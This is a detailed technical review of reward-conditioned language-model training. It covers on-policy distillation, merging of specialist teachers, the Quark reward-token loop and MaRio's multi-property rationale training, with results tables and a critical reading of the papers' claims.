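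Some recent variants relax the method's requirements. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that training on stored student outputs often works better than sampling new ones. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses one model as both teacher and student, so it needs no larger teacher, and only the teacher is given the correct solution. A similar approach might reduce MaRio's dependence on GPT-3, since MaRio's training questions come with correct answers, though not written solutions.

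### Merging several teachers

Developers can also train one specialist per skill and merge them into a single student. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a general model, then trained separate copies of it with RL for mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. A student that started from the same general model then wrote answers to prompts from all three areas, and the specialist for each area graded them token by token.

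On a scale where 0 is the starting model and 1 is the specialists' level, the student scored 0.94. The score was 0.88 for joint RL on all three areas, 0.82 for imitating the specialists' texts, and 0.33 for simply averaging the specialists' weights. A merged student with 309 billion parameters matched or beat its teachers on five of seven benchmarks.

Several developers have adopted this approach. *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists without task rewards. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) merges five to avoid a "see-saw effect" in which improving the model in one area makes it worse in another. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) merges a specialist in reasoning and agentic tasks with one in helpfulness, safety and conversation.

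All four systems choose the teacher by the type of task, which works when each prompt belongs to one specialist. MaRio's properties conflict within a single text because every rationale must be both plausible and free of repetition. Two recent methods address this harder case.

*SMOPD* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) trained one teacher per reward and averaged the teachers' probabilities for each next token. The student learned to match this average and also received the rewards directly. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to be both helpful and harmless. GDPO is an online RL method that rescales the rewards separately before adding them.

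| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO, both rewards weighted equally | 4.99 | 6.01 | 5.50 |
| Helpfulness teacher | 5.15 | 5.85 | 5.50 |
| Harmlessness teacher | 4.87 | 6.18 | 5.52 |
| Student, distillation only | 5.01 | 6.08 | 5.54 |
| Student, distillation and rewards | 5.10 | 6.18 | 5.64 |

Distillation alone put the student roughly midway between its teachers. Adding the rewards brought it close to the better teacher on each property, so most of the tradeoff was avoidable. The same reward models supplied the training rewards and scored the test answers, which limits the evidence. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the advantage over GDPO almost disappeared (5.590 against 5.583).

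In a tool-use task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model followed the required format in 8.8% of its answers after GDPO training and 97.5% after SMOPD. Changing the weights was enough to produce this gain without merging, since the format teacher, trained with 90% of the weight on format, also reached 97.5%, with slightly higher accuracy than the merged student. Merging did help on API-Bank, a separate tool-use test, where the student scored 87.1% and its teachers 80.2% and 80.9%.

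*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) ranks the properties instead of averaging the teachers. The method checks each text the student writes for the properties in order, and the specialist teacher for the first property that falls short grades the text. For example, a wrong answer goes to the correctness specialist, while a correct, well-reasoned answer that is too long goes to the conciseness specialist. The method also removes any part of a specialist's correction that would work against a higher-ranked specialist's correction.

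They tested this on mathematics problems with four specialists and five properties. The table lists the properties in order of priority and gives each model's improvement as a percentage of the best specialist's improvement.

| Model | Correct answer | Correct reasoning | Checking | Efficiency | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness specialist alone | 100 | 100 | 8 | −9 | 13 | 42 |
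| Student merged by priority | 91 | 89 | −7 | −2 | 28 | 40 |
| Equal average of weights | 31 | 52 | −2 | 29 | 40 | 30 |

The ranking protected the top two properties far better than averaging the weights did. But the correctness specialist did about as well overall without merging, so the other three teachers added little beyond some conciseness. Strict priorities can leave the lower-ranked specialists with few texts to grade. With only two specialists, the student kept the full gains in accuracy and reasoning quality and 47% of the gain in conciseness, but the accuracy and reasoning specialist alone had 39% of the conciseness gain.

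*No Pain, More Gain* (2026) found that when there are several teachers, the student's starting point also strongly affects how much of each teacher's ability it recovers. The paper got better results by adding more of the specialist weights for the weaker areas during training. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) keeps a frozen copy of the starting student as an extra teacher to prevent forgetting, much as MaRio's KL penalty holds the student near the SFT model.

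### Whether grading beats imitation

Xie and colleagues dispute much of the claimed advantage of on-policy distillation. They compared it with SFT on filtered teacher outputs, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. With an 8-billion-parameter model, both methods recovered about 98% of the specialists' improvement on a mix of mathematics, instruction following and database tasks. Training took 26 GPU hours with SFT and 383 with on-policy distillation, though the SFT figure excludes the one-time compute used to generate the teachers' outputs. Results for three other models were similar.

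They also repeated four published comparisons, and the advantage of on-policy distillation shrank in each. In one, the published scores were 31.2 for on-policy distillation and 25.7 for SFT. With better tuning and filtered data, the gap was half a point (32.6 against 32.1).

These experiments merged skills from different kinds of task, so they don't show whether SFT would also match on-policy methods when properties conflict within one text. But they support MaRio's choice of plain imitation for its first stage, particularly where the teacher is larger than the student. When Xie and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with 8-billion-parameter teachers on three interactive tasks, SFT recovered 99% of the teachers' improvement, while on-policy distillation recovered 73%. However, SFT lowered scores on unrelated tasks by 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 for on-policy distillation.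 That would matter less for MaRio, which trains a separate student for each question set.

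## Training on one property: the Quark loop

MaRio's training loop comes from Quark, which Lu and colleagues designed to remove one unwanted property, such as toxicity, from a model that already writes fluently. That model can generate its own first training examples, so Quark doesn't need a teacher model. Quark can also start from existing outputs, as MaRio does with GPT-3's rationales.

### The algorithm

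Quark takes a pretrained model π₀, a set of prompts and a reward function. It makes a copy of the model, π, and adds K reward tokens to its vocabulary, r₁ to r_K. Training then goes as follows:

1. The model writes an output for each prompt.
2. The reward function scores the outputs, and Quark stores them in the data pool with their prompts and scores.
3. Quark sorts the whole pool by score and cuts it into K equal bins, or quantiles. Outputs in the lowest bin get the token r₁ and those in the highest get r_K.
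4. The model trains on examples from all K bins, each with its token in front of the prompt.
5. The model writes new outputs with r_K in front of every prompt, and the loop returns to step 2.

Users of the finished model also put r_K in front of their prompts.

Step 4 maximises the average, over examples drawn equally from all the bins, of

log π(y | x, r_k) − β · Σ_t KL_t, where KL_t = Σ_v π₀(v) log [π₀(v) / π(v)].

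The first term trains the model to imitate each output, given its prompt and the token for its bin. The second term, the KL penalty, compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token v at each position t in the output. The original model sees the prompt without a reward token.

This is the forward KL divergence, whereas the usual RL penalty is the reverse KL. The forward KL strongly discourages the model from dropping words and phrasings that the original model often uses.

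Sorting also lets Quark do without the second network that proximal policy optimization (PPO) usually trains. PPO was the leading online RL method for language models at the time. Its second network predicts the reward, and PPO learns from the difference between the actual and predicted scores, which keeps training stable. Quark uses only the order of the scores, so if they all lie between 0 and 1, squaring them would leave the labels unchanged.

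### One round with ten outputs

Suppose the reward measures how non-toxic a text is, from 0 to 1, and the pool holds five continuations of each of two prompts. One prompt is the start of a recipe and the other is the start of an angry political argument. The scores are invented. With K = 5, each of the five bins holds two of the ten outputs.

| Token | Sorted across the whole pool | Sorted within each prompt |
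|---|---|---|
| r₅ | recipe 0.97, recipe 0.96 | recipe 0.97, argument 0.92 |
| r₄ | recipe 0.95, recipe 0.94 | recipe 0.96, argument 0.80 |
| r₃ | argument 0.92, recipe 0.91 | recipe 0.95, argument 0.60 |
| r₂ | argument 0.80, argument 0.60 | recipe 0.94, argument 0.35 |
| r₁ | argument 0.35, argument 0.10 | recipe 0.91, argument 0.10 |

Quark uses the middle column. The model trains on all ten outputs, so it learns to respond to a prompt that starts with r₁ by writing the argument that scored 0.10, and to one that starts with r₅ by writing the recipe that scored 0.97.

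It then writes five new continuations of each prompt with r₅ in front. Suppose the recipes score 0.95, 0.96, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99, and the arguments score 0.50, 0.70, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.93. The pool now has 20 outputs, which are sorted again into bins of four. The old recipe that scored 0.96 drops from r₅ to r₄, and the old argument that scored 0.60 drops from r₂ to r₁. The average score in the top bin rises from 0.965 to 0.98, so r₅ now stands for higher-scoring text than before. Lu and colleagues saw this in their toxicity experiment, where the text in every bin became less toxic as training went on.

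Keeping the old outputs slows the rise in reward. Consider the simple case of a single prompt, a model that learns perfectly and no KL penalty. After one round with K = 5, the model conditioned on r₅ produces text like the best fifth of the original outputs. After a second round, r₅ stands for the best 1 in 15 of the original outputs, rather than the 1 in 25 it would reach if that round used only new text, because half the pool is still old text.

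### Hard prompts and bad outputs

In the example, the r₅ bin contains only recipes, even after the second round. No argument gets above r₃, although 0.92 may be about the best possible for a continuation of that prompt. The best argument also shares a bin with the worst recipe. Sorting across the whole pool therefore mixes up the quality of an output with the difficulty of its prompt. The part of the label that reflects the prompt is redundant, because the prompt is already in the model's input.

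When a user then asks for an r₅ continuation of an argument, the model has no example of one, so it has to apply what it learned from recipes.

The table's last column shows the alternative, sorting the outputs for each prompt separately. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues did this in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), where they rebuilt Quark to summarise Reddit posts with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. They sampled 96 summaries of each post, sorted them into five bins and trained on two from each bin. They call the change "crucial for training" but give no results without it. The change also requires more sampling, with 196,608 summaries for each round of 2,048 posts.

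Quark's original toxicity experiment worked without this change, probably because continuations of the same prompt could get very different scores. For about half of the test prompts, the original model wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. A summary's score may depend more on the post than a continuation's toxicity score depends on the prompt.

Sorting within each prompt has a drawback. The recipe that scored 0.91 gets the same label as the argument that scored 0.10, so using the top token means requesting the best output available for the prompt, however good or bad that is. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used online RL method, also scores outputs relative to others for the same prompt. According to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), GRPO subtracts the average score for the prompt and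 divides by the standard deviation. The best argument would then get 1.23 and the best recipe 1.17, although the recipe's raw score is higher.

### Toxicity and sentiment

Lu and colleagues ran their main experiment on GPT-2 large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters. They trained it on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. Perspective API, Google's toxicity-scoring service, supplied the reward, and they set K to 5.

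For each of 10,000 test prompts, the researchers sampled 25 continuations and recorded the highest toxicity score. The table shows the average of these scores, along with the result for prompts from a story-writing dataset that they hadn't used in training.

| Model | Average maximum toxicity | On story prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.572 | 11.31 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.442 | 31.21 |
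| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.343 | 32.41 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.234 | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.193 | 12.47 |

DAPT continues GPT-2's pretraining on non-toxic text. DExperts adjusts each next-token choice with two extra models, one trained on non-toxic text and one on toxic text. Both reduce fluency far more than Quark or PPO do.

Quark's lead over PPO is less secure. Lu and colleagues didn't have the computing power to repeat each run enough times for error bars. Human raters found Quark's text less toxic than PPO's in 12% of comparisons and more toxic in another 12%, but they favoured Quark on the story prompts, by 15% to 8%.

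The Perspective scoring service also changed. In late 2023, Abadal Lloret and colleagues tested the same trained Quark model with the version then available and measured an average maximum toxicity of 0.148 instead of 0.196. That difference is more than twice the gap between Quark and PPO, so toxicity results from different years are not comparable.

For sentiment, Lu and colleagues kept the same model and settings and used a sentiment classifier as the reward. After neutral prompts, Quark produced positive text 95.0% of the time and PPO 94.1%, compared with 50% for GPT-2. After negative prompts, which GPT-2 never continued positively, Quark produced positive text 46.6% of the time and PPO 43.1%. Conditioning Quark on the same top token therefore produced positive text about half as often after negative prompts as after neutral ones. When the goal was negative text, Quark again did somewhat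 better than PPO.

### Repetition

The third experiment used GPT-2 base, the smallest GPT-2 model, after ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles. The reward was the within-text diversity score that MaRio later adopted, and K was 8. To make sure the pool contained repetitive text, the researchers generated half of the new samples in each round with greedy decoding, which is especially prone to repetition.

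The Quark paper compares Quark with *unlikelihood training*, which directly penalises repetition. It adds −log(1 − π(c)) to the training loss for each token c that the model shouldn't repeat, where π(c) is the probability the model gives c. This term is close to zero when π(c) is low and rises steeply as π(c) approaches 1.

| Training | Diversity | Overall human rating (out of 5) | Perplexity on real articles |
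|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.04 | 1.96 | 24.2 |
| Quark | 0.35 | 2.77 | 26.2 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.61 | 3.00 | 28.6 |
| Quark and unlikelihood | 0.67 | 3.87 | 28.0 |

Unlikelihood training alone beat Quark alone on diversity because it identifies the exact tokens to avoid, whereas Quark uses one score for the whole passage. Unlikelihood training has this advantage only for properties that can be traced to single tokens with a formula, which excludes toxicity scores from an outside service.

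The combination did best on diversity and came close to the 4.07 rating for human-written text. But raters agreed only moderately, and text could score high without making sense. For a passage about an air force officer, the ordinary model wrote that he was promoted to lieutenant colonel every year from 1951 to 1963. The combined method produced a varied but contradictory biography, which gave 1953 as the year he died and 1963 as the year he married.

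### Which parts of the loop matter

Lu and colleagues changed one or two parts of the toxicity set-up at a time and measured the results on a separate set of prompts.

| New text sampled with | Bins used in training | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | All | 0.194 | 12.72 |
| Random tokens | All | 0.286 | 12.40 |
| Original model | All | 0.291 | 12.53 |
| Top token | Best only | 0.115 | 21.92 |
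| No token | Best only | 0.263 | 14.19 |

Without the loop, reward-conditioned training achieved about 70% of the full method's reduction in toxicity. The run that sampled only from the original model scored 0.291 on the test prompts, compared with 0.527 for GPT-2. Sampling with random tokens barely reduced toxicity further, so the loop's benefit came from sampling with the top bin's token, which was most likely to produce better text than the pool already held.

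Training only on the best bin gave the lowest toxicity, 0.115, but the share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the few texts in that bin.

The last row is puzzling because toxicity after best-bin training was more than twice as high without the token. The token is the same in every example, so it carries no information and removing it should make little difference.

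**Number of bins.** With K bins, the top token stands for the best 1/K of the pool, so more bins make it more selective. Lu and colleagues tried values of K between 2 and 10 and found that more bins lowered toxicity but slightly reduced fluency. By Bayes' rule, if a fraction q of a prompt's outputs falls in the top bin, imitating only those outputs moves the model a KL divergence of log(1/q) from the original. For a prompt with the average fraction, 1/K, this is log K, or 1.6 with five bins and 2.3 with ten. For a hard prompt with only 1% of its outputs in the top bin, it is 4.6, so the same token requires a much larger change.

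**Weight of the KL penalty.** Raising the weight, β, made the text more fluent but slightly more toxic. At the chosen value of 0.05, the penalty had a modest effect. Removing it lowered toxicity from 0.194 to 0.192 and raised perplexity from 12.72 to 13.29. Abadal Lloret and colleagues found the penalty more important in their own toxicity experiment, where it kept the model from writing harmless gibberish. It made little difference for summarisation, so they dropped it there. They suggest it mattered less because the summariser had already been through SFT and had a clearer task.

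**Exact or approximate penalty.** Quark computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary. An approximation that takes less computation uses only the token v that occurs in the text, and equals log [π₀(v) / π(v)]. Suppose the original model π₀ gives "kind" and "awful" a probability of 0.5 each, and the trained model π gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The exact penalty is 0.51. The approximate penalty is −0.59 if the text contains "kind" and 1.61 if it contains "awful".

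With the approximate penalty, perplexity was 13.86, worse than the 13.29 with no penalty. Lu and colleagues attribute the worse result to this noise, but there may be a simpler reason. The original model's probabilities don't change during training, so subtracting β · log [π₀(v) / π(v)] has the same effect as adding β · log π(v), which only puts 5% more weight on imitation. If the training code followed the printed formula, the approximate penalty did nothing to hold the model near the original, and the difference between 13.29 and 13.86 is mostly chance. The exact penalty lowered perplexity from 13.29 to 12.72, an improvement no larger than that difference.

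**Frequency of sampling.** The researchers fixed training at 8,000 steps and varied how often the model added new text to the pool, from once to 16 times. More frequent sampling gave less toxic and more varied text. Perplexity fell at first, probably because a larger pool reduces overfitting, and then rose as the model moved further from the original. They chose 16 rounds, or one every 500 steps.

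### Adapters and style transfer

Quark updates every parameter of the model, which takes a lot of computation for a large model and is impossible for one whose parameters are secret. *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)* (Lu, Brahman and colleagues, 2023) instead uses Quark to train a small second model, called an adapter. At each step, the program multiplies the large model's next-token probabilities by the adapter's and rescales the products to sum to 1. If the large model gives "awful" 0.4 and "kind" 0.6, and the adapter gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the products are 0.04 and 0.54, so the chance of "awful" drops from 40% to 7% after rescaling.

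An adapter trained for GPT-2 also worked on GPT-3, where it cut average maximum toxicity from 0.275 to 0.150 without loss of fluency. The choice of training algorithm made little difference. On GPT-2, the adapter's average maximum toxicity was 0.138 with Quark, 0.125 with PPO and 0.136 with NLPO, a variant of PPO. This is some evidence against Quark having a general advantage over PPO.

Hallinan, Brahman and colleagues (2023) used Quark in *STEER* to train a model to rewrite text in any of 11 styles, including Shakespeare, song lyrics and the Bible. Their starting model could paraphrase but not imitate a style, so before starting the online loop, they built a pool of 2.2 million rewritten texts with the help of style-specific models and trained the model on it offline.

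The finished model had 775 million parameters. On a score that multiplies style, fluency and similarity of meaning, it averaged 34.3, compared with 14.7 for GPT-3 with ten examples in its prompt. Most of the lead came from style, though human judges found that GPT-3 kept the meaning much better. Hallinan and colleagues also tried using a separate reward token for each of the three scores, as MaRio does.

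### Words in place of reward tokens

A new reward token has no meaning to the model before training. Abadal Lloret and colleagues replaced Quark's five tokens with phrases the model already knew, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". Average maximum toxicity was 0.082, compared with 0.148 for the original Quark model scored with the same version of Perspective. Perplexity was about the same.

The summarisation experiment also compared reward tokens with words, and "Excellent" replaced the top token. GPT-4 judged the resulting summaries against those from a PPO model.

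| Model | Reward score | Preferred to PPO | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3.38 | – | 68 |
| Quark | 3.52 | 36% | 49 |
| Words as labels | 3.58 | 50% | 46 |

Quark got a higher reward than PPO but lost most of the comparisons judged by GPT-4. Its summaries were shorter than PPO's, and GPT-4 tends to pick longer ones. Length can't fully explain the result, though, because the model trained with words wrote even shorter summaries and tied with PPO. Quark apparently raised its reward partly in ways that didn't make GPT-4 more likely to pick its summaries. It used about 19,000 training prompts, compared with 116,000 for PPO.

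Free-form feedback worked less well than fixed phrases. When GPT-3.5 wrote its own feedback on each summary, training did not improve the model. GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory feedback on the same summary.

### Tests on newer models

No published work appears to test Quark on a language model released in 2025 or 2026. The method closest to the full loop replaces reward tokens with written feedback. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, to solve mathematics questions using comments from GPT-5-nano. Their first stage used one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, which avoids the prompt-difficulty problem because correct and incorrect answers come from the same questions.

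After this offline stage, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 28.8%, barely above the original model's 27.0%. The model then repeatedly answered problems with a favourable comment placed in front of them, received new comments on its answers and trained on them. This raised accuracy to 38.7%, about the same as GRPO's 38.4%. Most of the gain came from the loop, unlike in Quark's toxicity experiment, where most of it came without the loop.

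The offline model had also learned to do badly on request. On one test, it got 68.5% of the answers right after a favourable comment and 17.1% after an unfavourable one. Lu and colleagues had anticipated with Quark that a model trained on toxic text labelled r₁ will write toxic text when asked for r₁. They suggest deleting the parameters for the low-reward tokens before releasing a model, which makes such requests harder but doesn't remove what the model has learned. According to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained on feedback may also learn to follow a critique even when it is wrong.

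Luo and colleagues also found that the loop could become self-reinforcing. When the favourable comments praised concise answers, the model wrote shorter answers, received more praise for brevity and shortened them again. The researchers had to remove comments about length to stop this.

*RC-GRPO* (2026) also uses reward tokens to train agents that use software tools over several turns. It first fine-tunes the model on successful and failed attempts, with a high-reward or low-reward token before each of the agent's turns, and then trains it further with GRPO. In GRPO, a group of attempts that all get the same score provides no training signal, but a model that has learned to succeed or fail depending on the token can produce groups with mixed scores.

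## Training on several properties: MaRio

With Quark, each output carries one reward token, so a user can ask for only one kind of score. In MaRio, Ramnath and colleagues give each property its own set of tokens. MaRio scores every output on plausibility, consistency, diversity and task correctness. It then sorts the whole data pool into bins separately for each property, and gives each output one token per property to mark its bin. The first three properties have five bins each, and correctness has two, for right and wrong answers. This adds 17 tokens, with 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 250 possible combinations.

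One question in NumerSense, a set about everyday numbers, asks for the missing word in "People have no more than ___ legs". The SFT model's rationale was "People have four legs." Suppose it then answered "four". With invented scores, the labelled training example would look like this:

| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Plausibility | score 0.05, token 1 of 5 |
| Consistency | score −0.30, token 1 of 5 |
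| Diversity | score 1.00, token 5 of 5 |
| Correctness | score 0, token 1 of 2 |
| Question | People have no more than ___ legs. |
| Output to imitate | People have four legs. So the answer is four. |

The rationale is false but not repetitive, and its labels record both facts. Training raises the probability of this rationale given the question and these four tokens. The objective is the same as Quark's, but with four tokens instead of one.

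Users of the finished model supply the top token for every property, here 5, 5, 5 and 2. MaRio's rationale for the same question was "People have two legs."

The diversity token carries little information on NumerSense because the SFT model's average diversity is already 1.00 after rounding. Nearly all outputs tie, so dividing them into five equal bins is arbitrary. The token for wrong answers is missing from the teacher's examples because Ramnath and colleagues kept only the GPT-3 rationales that led to the right answer. The token appears once the student's own mistakes are added to the pool.

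### Separate tokens or one product

A simpler way to handle several properties is to multiply the scores and run Quark unchanged on the product. In the museum example, A, which is plausible but repetitive, and C, which is false but varied, both have a product of 0.09. They get the same token, so the model can't learn from the token which one was plausible.

Separate tokens preserve this difference. The model can learn the effect of each token from every output that carries it, whatever other tokens that output has. It can then combine those effects when prompted, even if few outputs in the pool carry every top token. The training objective doesn't guarantee anything about combinations that never occurred, so whether the combination works depends on how well the network generalises.

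Multiplication also handles some of MaRio's scores badly. Every wrong answer has a correctness score of 0, so its product is 0 however good or bad the rationale was. Negative consistency scores cause a worse problem, because they can put a correct answer below every wrong one and rank less plausible rationales higher. For example, a correct answer with a diversity of 1, a consistency of −0.05 and a plausibility of 0.9 has a product of −0.045, and lowering its plausibility to 0.1 raises the product to −0.005. Unless Ramnath and colleagues rescaled consistency before multiplying, their product baseline had this flaw, and it would have mattered most on StrategyQA, where the SFT model's average consistency was −0.02.

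A product of scores can be modified so that one bad score doesn't reduce the whole reward to zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, multiplies the reward by 1 − λ · (share of steps with a given fault) for each of four faults, with every λ below 1. At λ = 0.5, a solution in which every step is redundant loses half its reward instead of all of it. Different mixtures of faults can still produce the same reward.

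Hallinan and colleagues compared the two kinds of label in STEER, their system for rewriting text in another style. They trained both versions for 15,000 steps. The three scores all lie between 0 and 1, so their product can't be negative. The last column shows the product of the three scores for each text, averaged over texts.

| Reward tokens | Style | Fluency | Meaning kept | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
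| One, for the product | 42.8 | 79.0 | 62.6 | 19.9 |
| Three, one per score | 47.0 | 83.6 | 71.5 | 27.4 |

The separate tokens did better than the single token on every measure, including the product, which was all that token represented. Hallinan and colleagues attribute this to the more detailed training signal.

Some of the advantage of separate tokens may also come from making a more selective request. With five bins, the top token for a product stands for the best 20% of outputs, while asking for the top fifth on three unrelated properties at once narrows the request to 0.8% of outputs (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). In Quark's toxicity experiment, using more bins lowered toxicity even with only one property. A fairer test would give the product more bins. The STEER result is also not fully independent support for MaRio, because three of STEER's six researchers also worked on MaRio.

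### Classic and Additive training

Ramnath and colleagues tried two training schedules. *Classic* MaRio attaches all four tokens to every example from the first step. *Additive* MaRio begins with one property and adds the others at fixed points. If diversity came first, the example about legs would start with only its diversity token, gain a second token at a later stage, and have all four in the last stage.

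Both versions need an order for the tokens. In Classic, the order only determines each token's position in the input. In Additive, it also determines how long the model trains on each property. New tokens in Additive can go to the left or the right of the old ones, so the 24 possible orders of four properties give 48 variants.

Testing them all would have taken too long, so the researchers ranked the properties by how well the SFT model already did on each, using the formula

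strength = (max − r) / (max − min),

where r is the SFT model's average score on the validation questions, and max and min are the highest and lowest possible scores. Despite its name, this formula gives larger values to weaker properties. The SFT model's test scores on StrategyQA show the effect:

| Property | SFT score | "Strength" |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Consistency | −0.02 | 0.51 |
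| Correctness | 57.64% | 0.42 |
| Diversity | 0.95 | 0.05 |

In their worked example, Ramnath and colleagues treat the property with the smallest value as the weakest, but under their formula it is the strongest. They report using the order "strongest to weakest" on StrategyQA, so training may have begun either with diversity, which was already near its maximum, or with plausibility, which was furthest from its maximum. Anyone repeating the experiment from the written description would have to try both orders.

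The formula also sets the minimum accuracy at zero, although blind guessing gets half of StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions right. With a minimum of 50%, the value for correctness would be 0.85 instead of 0.42, and correctness would drop from the second-best property to the worst.

In the reported runs, the strongest property comes first for StrategyQA, QuaRel and QASC, and the weakest comes first for OpenBookQA and NumerSense. Ramnath and colleagues don't give the scores for the orders they rejected, so how much the order matters is unknown.

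A related choice is where to put the reward token. Quark puts it before the prompt. *MindFlow+* (2025) found that a customer-service agent followed its reward token better when the token came after the description of the situation, just before the reply. Position may matter less for T5-Large, because its encoder processes the whole input at once instead of from left to right.

### Results on five question sets

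Ramnath and colleagues trained a separate T5-Large model for each question set. The model generated one or two new outputs for each training question every 300 steps on StrategyQA and QuaRel, and every 4,000 steps on the other three sets. A MaRio run took about a day on two GPUs, compared with about four hours on one GPU for SFT.

They compared MaRio with four baselines built on the same model: SFT, Quark with the product of the scores as its reward, and two methods that imitated filtered outputs without any tokens. One of these two kept every output with a correct answer, and the other also required plausibility, consistency and diversity to exceed set thresholds. The table gives the average of the four measures on a scale from 0 to 100.

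| Question set | SFT | Product | Filter: correct | Filter: all four | Classic | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 58.66 | 59.75 | 59.39 | 60.34 | 60.94 | 63.27 |
| QuaRel | 75.50 | 76.71 | 76.38 | 75.74 | 78.35 | 77.75 |
| OpenBookQA | 66.79 | 66.54 | 68.47 | 63.28 | 68.64 | 68.29 |
| NumerSense | 66.18 | 67.69 | 68.32 | 65.68 | 69.95 | 69.44 |
| QASC | 64.54 | 63.60 | 62.82 | 63.38 | 66.41 | 66.28 |

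MaRio has the best average on all five datasets. Its lead over the best baseline ranges from 0.17 points on OpenBookQA to 2.93 on StrategyQA. Classic beats Additive on four of the datasets, by at most 0.6 points. Additive wins on StrategyQA by 2.33 points, and about half of that margin comes from its higher accuracy (65.07% against 60.26%).

On three datasets, filtering on all four properties did worse than filtering on correct answers alone. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell to 56.63%, seven points below SFT. This is likely because filtering left too little training data. If 60% of outputs passed each of four unrelated tests, only 13% would pass all four. MaRio applies similar standards but also trains on the rejected outputs, which it labels, so this comparison supports the argument that low-scoring examples are useful when data is limited.

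The accuracy gains are less certain than they appear from the averages. The reported percentages are consistent with test sets of 199 to 926 questions, so the gains can be converted into numbers of questions. The last column gives the share of questions on which at least two of the three annotators preferred only MaRio's rationale, not the SFT model's.

| Question set | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, better MaRio version | Extra correct answers | Human preference for MaRio |
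|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 57.64% | 65.07% | 34 of 458 | 83.15% |
| QuaRel | 76.99% | 79.89% | 16 of 552 | 75.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 63.65% | 66.06% | 12 of 498 | 71.49% |
| NumerSense | 46.23% | 55.28% | 18 of 199 | 67.44% |
| QASC | 58.64% | 60.15% | 14 of 926 | 66.6% |

If the two models' answers are treated as separate samples, the gains on StrategyQA and NumerSense are about twice the standard error. The gains on the other three sets are about one standard error or less, so they could be due to chance. On every set, Ramnath and colleagues mark at least two of the three rationale scores as significantly better than SFT's, but they mark none of the accuracy gains as significant.

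MaRio's advantage is much larger in human preferences than in the automatic scores. On QASC, average plausibility rose only from 0.44 to 0.47, yet annotators preferred MaRio's rationale on two thirds of the questions. This is partly because a preference rate measures how often one rationale is better, not by how much. Many of the SFT model's rationales also contain errors that are obvious to a reader. When asked whether a beard is moss, the SFT model first called it facial hair and then "a plant that provides shelter to the moss". MaRio's rationale was "A beard is a type of hair that grows on a human."

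On OpenBookQA, annotators preferred MaRio's rationales to those from the filter for correct answers by 70% to 23% overall, but by smaller margins on individual properties. They found MaRio's rationale more plausible on 49.5% of questions and the filter's on 32.6%. For consistency, the figures were 48.0% and 37.3%. Something beyond these two properties must have influenced the overall choice. Annotators may have liked shorter or more direct rationales, but they weren't asked about that.

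### How much one property achieves alone

Ramnath and colleagues also compared MaRio with Quark models trained on one property each, because a single well-chosen reward might improve on SFT just as much. They skipped diversity on NumerSense, where it had no room to improve.

| Question set | SFT | Best single property | Its average | Better MaRio version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 58.66 | Plausibility | 60.21 | 63.27 |
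| QuaRel | 75.50 | Plausibility | 78.66 | 78.35 |
| OpenBookQA | 66.79 | Consistency | 68.69 | 68.64 |
| NumerSense | 66.18 | Consistency | 69.07 | 69.95 |
| QASC | 64.54 | Plausibility | 64.60 | 66.41 |

Training on one property was enough to match MaRio on QuaRel and OpenBookQA. On StrategyQA, MaRio's advantage depends heavily on the Additive version, since the Classic version scored 60.94, only 0.73 above the best single-property run.

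Ramnath and colleagues argue that MaRio is nevertheless the only method that improves all the properties over SFT. Their own table contradicts this for OpenBookQA, where two single-property runs did the same:

| OpenBookQA | Accuracy | Plausibility | Diversity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.65% | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Quark, correctness only | 64.46% | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Quark, consistency only | 66.27% | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
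| Classic MaRio | 66.06% | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

On QASC, meanwhile, neither version of MaRio raised consistency above SFT's 0.19, at least to two decimal places.

Training on one property can improve the others if they are positively correlated with it. Suppose two scores each follow a bell curve and have a correlation of ρ. Selecting the top fifth of outputs on the first score raises that score by an average of 1.40 standard deviations and the second by ρ × 1.40. Even though the second score isn't rewarded, it rises by 0.70 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.5 and falls by 0.28 at a correlation of −0.2.

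Some of MaRio's properties should be positively correlated because the model writes its rationale before its answer. A rationale that supports the correct answer makes that answer more likely, so training for consistency should also improve accuracy. On OpenBookQA, NumerSense and QASC, training on consistency alone gave higher accuracy than training on correctness alone, though only by five to nine questions.

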